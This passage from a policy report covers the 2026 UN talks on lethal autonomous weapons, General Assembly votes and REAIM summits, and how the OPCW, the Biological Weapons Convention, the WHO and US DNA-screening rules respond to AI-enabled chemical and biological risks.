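3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** None is known. More than 20 states have nominated centres for a UN network on AI capacity-building, but they did so before the Dialogue met, at Guterres's invitation.
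4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** China would have, since it proposed its World AI Cooperation Organization a month before the Assembly set the terms of the Dialogue. El Salvador and Kazakhstan described AI laws in Geneva that they had already passed. The Dialogue has a better chance of making a difference in countries such as Cambodia, which was still preparing its national framework when its minister spoke.

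## The talks on autonomous weapons and military AI

The UN's scientific panel and its Dialogue are restricted to civilian AI. Governments discuss AI weapons mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. In September 2026, after twelve years of talks, they agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and a set of possible rules. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn these into an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

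### How the Convention works

The Convention is a framework to which states attach protocols, each on one kind of weapon. The five so far include one on incendiary weapons and one on mines and booby traps. A state that joins must accept at least two of them. Campaigners often cite the protocol on blinding lasers, because states agreed on it in 1995, before any army had used such lasers widely.

Members decide by consensus, so any government can block a proposed protocol on its own, without giving reasons. States accepted this rule because it keeps the main military powers in the talks, and a weapons treaty does little good if only countries without the weapons join. But the rule also lets those powers take part for years without agreeing to anything.

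Governments frustrated with UN weapons talks have twice negotiated bans outside them. After a weak agreement on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and 122 of them signed it the next year. Norway began a similar process on cluster munitions that produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined either treaty. Both bans changed which weapons many armies stocked, but Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states had left the landmine treaty by early 2026 because they feared a Russian attack.

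### From a first discussion to a draft

Members first discussed autonomous weapons at an informal meeting in May 2014. A formal Group of Governmental Experts followed in 2017, and in 2019 states endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that the law of war applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for them. In 2023 states told the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a list of good practices, so supporters and opponents of a treaty could each read it their own way.

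The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, introduced a "rolling text" in 2024, a draft that he revised after each round of comments. The group spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years. Many governments thought the draft was good enough well before the end, and by the last day 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate from it, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were members of the Convention. That is a majority of its members, but the Convention does not decide by majority vote.

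### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In paragraph 25 of the final report, the experts describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. A hobby drone that follows a cyclist by camera does not fit this description because it carries no weapon, but it probably would if a soldier attached a grenade and let the software choose whom to follow.

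The chair told delegates that a system's capabilities matter, not its intended purpose, according to a UN transcript of the last day. The group had considered definitions based on purpose but had not adopted them. He also explained how the description treats groups of targets. Officers who pick out a particular enemy formation and send a weapon after it have chosen the targets, but if they tell a drone to search for tanks and it decides which ones to attack, the system has chosen them.

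The description could also cover equipment not usually considered a weapon. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", while the final version only requires them to operate together. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the example of a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the old wording would have excluded the station. The chair said the new wording means the same thing, but the article casts doubt on this because a modern network may use different sensors to find, confirm and attack a target from one moment to the next.

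The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its members to review whether a new weapon is lawful. A broader description might oblige a state to include the weather station in that review, though it does not make the station illegal. Many armies buy satellite images and cloud computing from civilian companies, so such a review could extend well into the civilian economy.

### Two tiers of rules

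Most governments that want a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), follows this approach.

Its first tier bans autonomous weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. It also bans the use of a system whose effects an army cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. Much of this is already illegal whatever the weapon. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, therefore wants a future treaty to ban systems designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would allow other autonomous weapons to be used only against objectives that are military by nature. A tank is always military, but a lorry becomes a lawful target only because of what it is carrying or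 doing, which is harder for a machine to judge.

The second tier regulates weapons that remain legal. Among other things, the draft asked states to:

- limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks
- stop a system from significantly changing its own mission, for instance by learning during an operation, unless a human intervenes
- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
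- test it realistically and train the people who use it

Limiting where and how long a weapon operates can matter as much as supervising it. A drone that searches one field for ten minutes may endanger fewer civilians than one that searches a province for a day, even if an operator occasionally checks on the second drone.

### The dispute over human control

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and it became the main demand of people who want a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, argues in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that nobody can be properly accountable for a weapon without such control, and that users must understand how the weapon works. The coalition wants the requirement in binding law.

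The United States has preferred the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The wording affects when a person has to be involved. A commander can exercise judgment before launch, by studying the area and choosing the settings, while "control" suggests that someone can still intervene afterwards. The December draft combined the two as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegates had already argued over what that meant.

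There is a good case for a standard that varies with the situation. A warship's gun may have only seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, and the ship could be sunk if an officer had to approve each shot. Few civilians are likely to be near the ship, whereas the same gun in a city would need much closer supervision. But a flexible standard also lets an army decide that almost any arrangement is appropriate. Russia told the September preparatory meeting for the Review Conference that human control is important and that states should decide for themselves what form it takes, but a rule applied that way would add little.

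A person can be required to approve each target and still have little control over the decision. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on an AI-suggested target before authorising a strike. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said analysts had to check targets independently.

### The last hours in September

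The experts' final session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On Friday evening the chair "stopped the clock", which lets diplomats keep working after a deadline without changing the official date. The report is dated 4 September, but according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), countries reached agreement on Saturday.

The United States and Russia used those hours to weaken the text, according to a Washington Post account based on documents and three people familiar with the talks (NV, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement*, 2026). The deletions included a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) adds that wording on operating the weapons in a "predictable and reliable"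 way was removed during the final 15 hours.

Austria made the same complaint in public, without naming anyone. At the preparatory meeting the following week, its delegate objected that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria still joined the consensus and wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations. Human Rights Watch also judged the text incomplete but sufficient in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026).

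The chair was generous in calling the report a "monumental result", but states had at least agreed on what they were discussing, which they had failed to do for most of the previous twelve years. The text also kept a reference to "control and human judgement".

Türkiye weakened even that agreement in a statement for the record. Its delegate said the paragraphs containing "must" only reflect duties each state already has, and that control and human judgement do not set a new legal standard. She also opposed treating the group's work as a step towards a binding treaty. Other governments did not have to accept this interpretation, but they now know that one member agreed to the text on the understanding that it creates no new legal duties.

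### The Review Conference of November 2026

Members hold a review conference about every five years, and the seventh opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. Guterres, who had set a 2026 deadline for a binding instrument, urged delegates to move towards one with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Midway through the week, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reported support from 98 states, equivalent in number to more than three-quarters of the Convention's membership.

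The conference never formally began its work. Russia objected to the European Union's speaking rights, so delegates could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure and spent the week in informal meetings. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, gave this account to Deen (2026) in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Because decisions required consensus, Russia could obstruct the talks first on procedure and then on substance.

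The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" during 2027 and 2028. According to Rauf, the agreed text omits the word "negotiate", and Russia insisted on removing "prohibitions and restrictions". Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, also blames Russia for blocking formal negotiations.

Like Russia, the United States and Israel oppose binding rules, which around 100 states favour, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), a report in the Austrian newspaper Heute, adds India to the opponents. Russia's position was the most explicit. In September its delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce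 harm to civilians.

A machine does not panic or take revenge, and a precise weapon can kill fewer bystanders than artillery. Whether autonomous weapons do so depends on how well they recognise civilians in smoke, in crowds or when an enemy tries to deceive them, and armies rarely publish test results. An army confident in its system could accept a rule requiring predictable effects, so the potential to spare civilians is a stronger argument against a total ban than against the second tier of rules.

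The campaign group Stop Killer Robots criticized the mandate as "watered-down" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half empty.

The choice of verb may matter less than they feared. In 2019 the General Assembly adopted a Russian-sponsored resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the result was a treaty. But that mandate specified a convention, while the one on autonomous weapons specifies only an instrument, and Russia, the United States or any other member can block it again in 2028.

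### The votes in New York

Supporters of new rules have also taken the issue to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Austria led the resolutions of 2023 and 2024. The Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes every member state, votes first, and the full Assembly votes some weeks later.

| Year | Committee: for, against, abstaining | Full Assembly: for, against, abstaining | Voted against in committee |
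|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

In autumn 2026, another resolution won 163 votes, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so support has hardly changed in four years. The fall to 152 in the full Assembly in 2023 was probably due more to absences than to states changing their minds, since that vote took place just before Christmas.

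The most important change was that the United States, which had supported the first two resolutions, opposed the third in 2025. By then President Trump had returned to office, and the text had become more ambitious. In it, the UN General Assembly asked members of the Convention to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation". The Biden administration had also opposed a binding treaty, so the American vote changed more than the policy behind it. Israel, which had abstained before, also voted against the 2025 resolution.

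Human Rights Watch (2024) listed Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the 15 states that abstained in the 2024 vote. None of the six had abstained the year before. All are close to Russia or at war with it, and their abstentions were a different kind of warning for campaigners. A drone that can finish its attack alone is very useful when jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. A government that expects to fight a larger army may not want to give up such drones, particularly if the larger army has refused to do so. India, which had previously voted against, also abstained in 2024.

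In 2023, Russia's delegate argued that the resolution was meant to undermine what states had built in the Convention (UN, 2023). Russia still calls the Convention the best forum and says that discussing the subject elsewhere would be counterproductive. This position serves Russia's interests, because the Convention is where it can prevent an agreement.

If the talks fail over the next two years, a majority in the UN General Assembly could go beyond resolutions and adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons by vote. It did this with the arms trade treaty in 2013, within a week of Iran, North Korea and Syria blocking consensus in March. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably not join a treaty on autonomous weapons. It could still put pressure on companies and allies, but it would do little to protect civilians in a war between states that had not joined.

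### AI in the rest of the military

Much military AI falls outside the Geneva talks because it doesn't fire anything. Armies use it to schedule repairs, interpret satellite images and suggest targets for people to approve. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on military AI as a whole, which the Netherlands and South Korea had drafted. The vote was 159 to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. In the resolution, the Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout an AI system's life and asked for governments' views.

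A second resolution followed in 2025. According to a UN transcript, it had 63 co-sponsors when the Netherlands presented it, and it proposed three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, with no fixed goal. The lack of a fixed goal makes the resolution easier to support than a weapons treaty, but also less likely to lead to one.

In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. More than 110 states supported it, but the United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it. AI could help a duty officer recognise a false alarm, but it could also produce a convincing one when there are only minutes to decide. Several nuclear powers have affirmed that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so those that voted against the resolution may have accepted this principle but objected to other countries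 scrutinising their command systems.

#### The REAIM summits and the American declaration

Governments have also tried voluntary agreements outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a short call to action there. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, a similar number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

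The series lost support as its documents became more practical and relations between the main military powers worsened. Unlike at the Convention, the American and Chinese refusals did not stop other countries from agreeing. A smaller group can develop testing and training procedures that larger powers may copy later, although it cannot make them do so.

At the first summit, the United States presented its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They promised to carry out legal reviews, test systems for well-defined uses, put senior officials in charge of high-consequence applications, and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the version that other states joined in November 2023 left this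 out.

The declaration is not binding and contains little about which weapons are unacceptable. Defence ministries can carry it out without waiting for Russia's consent, but governments can abandon it just as easily.

### Would weapons rules restrict civilian AI?

Dual use has been part of the Geneva debate for years. One of the 2019 guiding principles was that measures under the Convention should not hamper progress in, or access to, peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technology. At the final session in 2026, Türkiye, which has a large drone industry, said that nothing in the report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activity. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data.

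The concern is reasonable, because code that helps a delivery drone avoid power lines can also help an armed drone approach a trench. If a treaty treated all such code as a weapon component, a small robotics company might need lawyers and licences before selling to a farmer. Developing countries, which already worry about access to AI, would have reason to object.

Critics answer that rules can restrict how armies use the technology without restricting the technology itself. The December 2025 draft mostly takes this approach. Limits on where, when and against what a weapon may operate do not affect a delivery company. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent. It bans laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not surgical lasers or military laser rangefinders.

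The comparison works less well for autonomy. A laser weapon designed to blind is a distinct device, while a drone can become autonomous through a software update. The Convention has no inspectors, and even if it did, they might find no physical difference in the drone. After an attack, it may be hard to prove whether a pilot or the software chose the target. Rules based on use avoid burdening civilian developers, but they depend heavily on armies to keep honest records and investigate themselves.

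The draft was mainly about use, but it also asked states to take its rules into account during design and development, and not to manufacture autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. These duties would apply to defence laboratories and their suppliers but not to most civilian research, because the draft covered a program only as part of a combination that includes a weapon.

The rules would do less to stop people outside armies from building such weapons. In their 2025 resolution, states named proliferation to "unauthorized recipients and non-State actors" among their concerns, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned in November 2026 that autonomous weapons could soon be widely accessible. An armed group can buy small drones and download open-weight models that recognise objects.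 The December draft told states to prevent and punish violations by people under their jurisdiction, but until someone adds explosives, police cannot easily distinguish a workshop building such weapons from a hobby club.

### Where national policies came from

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomous weapons, on 21 November 2012, about eighteen months before the first meeting of the Geneva talks. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Certain autonomous systems need approval from senior officials both before development and before use. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews in urgent cases.

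The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, adding its own 2020 ethical principles for AI and more detail on reviews. The talks in Geneva had gone on for nearly nine years by then and could have affected the revision, but the Pentagon's rules already called for a new version after ten years, and the central requirement stayed the same.

Influence in the other direction is easier to see. The directive defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and the experts' 2026 description follows the same pattern. The American declaration of 2023, like Pentagon policy, emphasises senior review, testing and the ability to deactivate a system. Washington had largely modelled the declaration on its own practice, so it did not need to change much at home to comply.

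The talks' influence on Britain is less clear. In a 2022 policy on defence AI, its Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that would identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". British diplomats had by then discussed human control in Geneva for eight years, which probably helped officials to work out the position. But officials could also have taken wording from home to Geneva, where "context-appropriate" later appeared in the experts' draft. The policy still left Britain free to develop weapons with a good deal of autonomy.

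Such talks can have a modest effect even without a treaty. Governments that attend have to explain their policies, and military lawyers who have defended a position abroad may find it harder to ignore at home. In 2019, for example, Australia sent the experts a detailed account of how it controls weapons from design to use. Such an account makes a policy easier to check, but this one described controls Australia already had.

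### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The Convention's members produced a description of autonomous weapons, a set of possible rules and a mandate to keep working until 2028. The General Assembly adopted resolutions, and the REAIM summits and the United States produced voluntary commitments.
2. **Whom does it bind?** No state has a new legal duty as a result. The existing law of war already binds states that use autonomous weapons.
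3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** There is no clear case. The British policy of 2022 shares language with the talks, but its wording could have travelled in either direction.
4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** The United States had acted before the talks began. Britain probably needed a policy for its own armed forces whatever happened in Geneva. The talks had more room to influence governments without large AI weapons programmes, which make up most of the support for a treaty.

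## Chemical and biological misuse: how treaty bodies and the World Health Organization have responded to AI

Governments are still arguing over rules for autonomous weapons, but they banned chemical and biological weapons decades ago. Those bans apply however a weapon is designed, including with AI. But AI may make violations harder to spot, because a model that helps a chemist develop a medicine can also help someone develop a poison. The organisation that oversees the chemical ban has studied this problem in detail. The biological ban has no such organisation, and its member states have spent four years negotiating over whether to create even a scientific advisory body.

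### Two bans on purposes

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats any toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. A waterworks can store tonnes of chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but the chlorine that Syria's air force dropped on towns was a chemical weapon. The definition also covers toxic compounds that nobody has made yet, including any that an AI model might propose.

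Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) work largely from lists of chemicals, because they cannot observe a state's intentions. States must declare their work with certain listed chemicals, depending on the amount, and the inspectors visit plants to check. A newly invented poison would be illegal as a weapon but would not be on the lists. States first added to the lists in 2019, the year after attackers in the English city of Salisbury used an unlisted nerve agent.

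The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, similarly bans agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Washington Times (2025) put its membership at 189 states. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. Members negotiated a verification protocol in the 1990s, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

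Biological work is also hard to inspect because ordinary industries use much of the same equipment. Lewis (2026) notes in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* that earlier efforts at control considered restricting breweries.

### A warning by way of Switzerland

In 2022 researchers at an American company reported that someone could use an AI model for drug discovery to design toxic compounds. The work began when the Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss government's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, invited the company to consider how someone could misuse its technology, which the researchers admitted they had never really done. The laboratory regularly brings scientists, companies and arms control experts together to discuss advances that could affect the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention.

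Treaty experts learned of the risk because a Swiss laboratory thought to ask about it. There was no official channel for such a warning. Neither treaty requires software developers to declare anything, and drug companies usually present their work to other drug makers. The OPCW has scientific advisers, but they cannot follow every firm that uses AI, and the biological convention had no scientific body.

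The OPCW's scientific advisers had already discussed AI at a workshop in 2017 and recommended in 2018 that the organisation keep assessing it. They held another workshop in June 2022, three months after the researchers published their demonstration, but the OPCW describes this as a response to the 2018 recommendation. The demonstration probably added urgency to the existing work.

In October 2024 the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI, with 190 participants from 46 member states. According to OPCW (2025), the conference highlighted the need to make AI's benefits accessible to all regions and to help developing countries carry out the Convention.

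### What the OPCW's advisers recommended

The OPCW then appointed a working group of 15 experts from 14 member states for 2025. The European Union and the United States helped pay for it, and China hosted one of its three main meetings. The group's final report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains 16 recommendations, nearly all of them addressed to the OPCW's staff.

The group found that people could misuse AI tools to design or alter toxic chemicals with less time and expertise. It focused particularly on laboratories where AI plans experiments and robots carry them out, sometimes for customers far away. Investigators who suspect a weapons programme usually look for skilled chemists and unusual purchases, but a programme that rented a remote laboratory might show fewer of these signs. These laboratories are still mostly in advanced research centres, so the group recommended monitoring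 them.

It also recommended that the OPCW draw up a list of signs of AI misuse for national authorities, and contact companies whose chemistry software anyone can use without an identity check. The OPCW can warn these companies but must leave regulation to governments.

Much of the report discusses AI as a tool for inspectors. Member states submit declarations in several languages, and the group proposed a system that would digitise and translate them, extract the data and make it searchable, with an expert reviewing every record. Software could then look for inconsistencies, such as one country declaring exports of a chemical that the importing country never declared. The group also suggested models that help identify chemicals from sensor readings, simulated inspections for training, and a chatbot on a network with no internet connection.

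These are mostly plans. The group also advised the OPCW to hire data scientists and software engineers, without whom it would struggle to evaluate such systems, let alone build them.

The group also recommends that the OPCW explore using AI to predict unfamiliar chemical threats, so that it can prepare for them. These predictions would themselves be dual-use, because an attacker would find them useful too, and the OPCW is a known target. In 2018 Dutch authorities caught Russian military intelligence officers trying to hack its network from a car parked next door.

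### Four years of talks on the biological convention

In December 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus and covers seven topics, including scientific developments and verification. Its draft report would create one mechanism to review science and technology and report to members each year, and another to help countries use biology for peaceful purposes. A further group would work on verification.

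In Trieste in February 2024, IAP, a worldwide network of science academies, tested the idea of a scientific body. It asked 38 experts from 32 countries to consider AI as a trial topic, and they concluded that members need a continuous review of AI trends.

The working group tried to finish in December 2025 but could not adopt a final report, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025). At the annual meeting that followed, Russia blocked the agenda, and the meeting lasted one day instead of the planned three.

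When the group met again in August 2026, its chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, mentioned recent reports that scientists had used AI to design new viruses. He warned of a gap between such abilities and governments' capacity to prevent misuse. Delegates then spent much of the day objecting to wording they had accepted in informal talks. Meyer adjourned early and told them to "think about if they want to be serious", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

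By the end of the week, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the text. They were further from a final agreement than this figure suggests, because states can withdraw their support for any paragraph if they do not agree on the whole report, and the remaining 6.5 per cent includes some of the hardest disputes.

The decades-old dispute over trade comes directly from dual use, since a fermenter for a vaccine factory could also serve a weapons programme. Exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse a sale, and some importing countries want the right to challenge refusals. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, lists this among the issues that August's talks left deeply contested (*Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up*, 2026). Russia and Iran had also objected to parts of the draft in recent sessions.

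The group's last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026. Guterres told delegates by video that new tools were making the destructive power of biology "more accessible, and faster to unleash than ever before", and urged them to agree that week, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat*. Even if they agree, a review conference in 2027 still has to adopt the report. Meyer wanted that conference to put some decisions into effect immediately, because the next one is not due until 2032. Some delegates have wondered about working through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, if the talks fail.

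### Trump's AI verification system

In September 2025, President Trump promised the General Assembly an effort to enforce the biological convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", but he did not explain how it would work. The promise surprised diplomats because the United States had ended the earlier verification talks. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised members to stop analysing the details and use the political opening. This was sensible, because American opposition had been a major obstacle for 24 years.

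Little has come of the idea. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, by a long-standing observer of the talks, reports that the United States submitted no working paper on it that December. Instead, at a lunchtime event in Geneva, Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, suggested that AI could help states fill in their annual reports under the convention, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He said AI might eventually support verification, but did not mention AI when he discussed verification itself. The speakers also avoided questions about how to make such a system reliable. In August 2026 the American delegation was querying the words "legally-binding" in the draft's passage on verification.

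AI could help check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention by searching thousands of scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for laboratories that may deserve a closer look. Inspectors would still have to visit those laboratories, and the convention gives them no right to do so.

Mistakes could also be dangerous. Lewis recalls that in 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to link it to weapons. A government accused on the basis of an AI model's output would want to know who trained the model and on what data. The OPCW's plans are more convincing because experts would check the AI's work and the organisation already has inspectors to send.

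### Guidance from the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO) deals with dual use at an earlier stage, when scientists are deciding what to study and publish. Its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) asks governments, laboratories, funders, publishers and scientists to consider possible harm throughout a project. Before awarding a grant, for example, a funder might ask applicants how someone could misuse their results, while the plan is still easy to change. In 2024 the WHO updated its guidance on laboratory security to include risks from new technologies such as AI.

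All this is voluntary, and it depends on researchers recognising the danger in their own work. The drug developers of 2022 recognised it only after someone asked them about it. An engineer at an AI company may never see guidance written for laboratories and health ministries. The United States, the WHO's most important member on this subject, also left the organization in January 2026.

### How much AI raises the risk

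None of these bodies has measured how much AI adds to the danger. The UN's scientific panel said the size of the biological risk is poorly understood, and the panel is not allowed to study military programmes.

Lewis thinks biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI changes neither problem. He exaggerates how rarely anyone has used them. Japan spread plague in China during the Second World War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. But his wider point is supported by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks in the early 1990s, which failed even though the cult had money and trained scientists.

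The case for worrying more is that a shortage of expertise may have protected the public until now. The FBI concluded that an army scientist had sent the anthrax letters, and few people had his training. If a chatbot can replace some of that training, more people could get further than Aum did. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger safeguards to some models because they could not rule out that those models would significantly help a novice. They had not shown that the models would, and outsiders have reasonably disagreed about how much weight to give a precaution.

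Assessments also become outdated quickly. In March 2025 the US National Academies judged that existing AI tools could not design a new virus. By August 2026 American researchers had used AI to design new viruses, though these attack only bacteria and are meant to fight infections.

NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* suggests that what governments believe about a rival's abilities may matter more than the abilities themselves. A government that wrongly thought a rival was using AI to develop biological weapons might start its own programme.

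People who disagree about the risk can still agree on many precautions. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, because voluntary safeguards are not enough. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) argues that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as the threat. Better outbreak detection, for instance, is useful for both deliberate attacks and diseases that spread from animals.

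### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The most concrete national measures concern synthetic DNA, which researchers order from companies for work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests. Screening software compares each order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and the company checks the customer if there is a match. The ordering stage is a good point for a safeguard because a design produced on a computer, whether by a person or an AI, has to be physically made before it can cause harm.

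Companies began screening orders for synthetic DNA before governments asked them to. Scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002, and private organisations developed screening software a few years later. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal research funding, as President Biden's executive order on AI had required. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, but officials did not publish it until 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

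NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a US policy that requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code) and report flagged orders. The 2024 rules were due to start with a threshold of 200 nucleotides. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must not run any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

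It does not cover privately funded work. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Two bipartisan bills in Congress could close the gap. In June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry. DNA manufacturers also signed, and their support is more telling, though a law would help careful firms by making their competitors pay for screening too.

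A customer refused by one supplier of synthetic nucleic acids can try another abroad. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, report that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. An international standard would help, but Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that American rules could spread through trade, because foreign suppliers want American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives.

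There is no sign that the US rules came from Geneva, The Hague or the WHO. They grew out of industry practice, an order on AI and an order on risky biological research. The order on biological research also led to a wider policy on high-risk research in July 2026, which calls for monitoring AI dangers, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). If anything, the United States took its domestic policy to Geneva, where DiNanno recommended DNA screening as a way to strengthen the biological convention eleven months before his government finished its new rules.

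### The four questions

1. **What did the forum produce?** The OPCW's advisers produced a report with 16 recommendations, and the WHO issued guidance. Members of the biological convention have a nearly complete draft report.
2. **Whom does it bind?** The two conventions bind their members, and their bans include weapons that someone designs with AI. The newer advice on AI binds nobody.
3. **Which national law or institution can be traced to it?** Laws against the weapons themselves can. The US Congress passed the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989 to implement the biological convention, and Britain passed its Chemical Weapons Act in 1996 to implement the chemical one. No national rule on AI or DNA screening is known to have come from these bodies.
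4. **Would the state have acted anyway?** On DNA screening, the United States did. On the weapons themselves, many countries would probably have weaker laws without the conventions, which oblige members to enforce the bans at home. OPCW advice on AI is most likely to matter in countries that rely on the organisation for training.

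## Export controls on dual-use goods: the Wassenaar Arrangement and the national rules on AI chips

States also control exports, because banning a weapon does not stop anyone from buying the equipment to make it. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, an informal body, 42 states agree on what to control. The Arrangement cannot compel its members, but it has changed national law more directly than most UN texts have. The United States, however, wrote its rules on AI chips on its own.

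### From a proposal to a customs check

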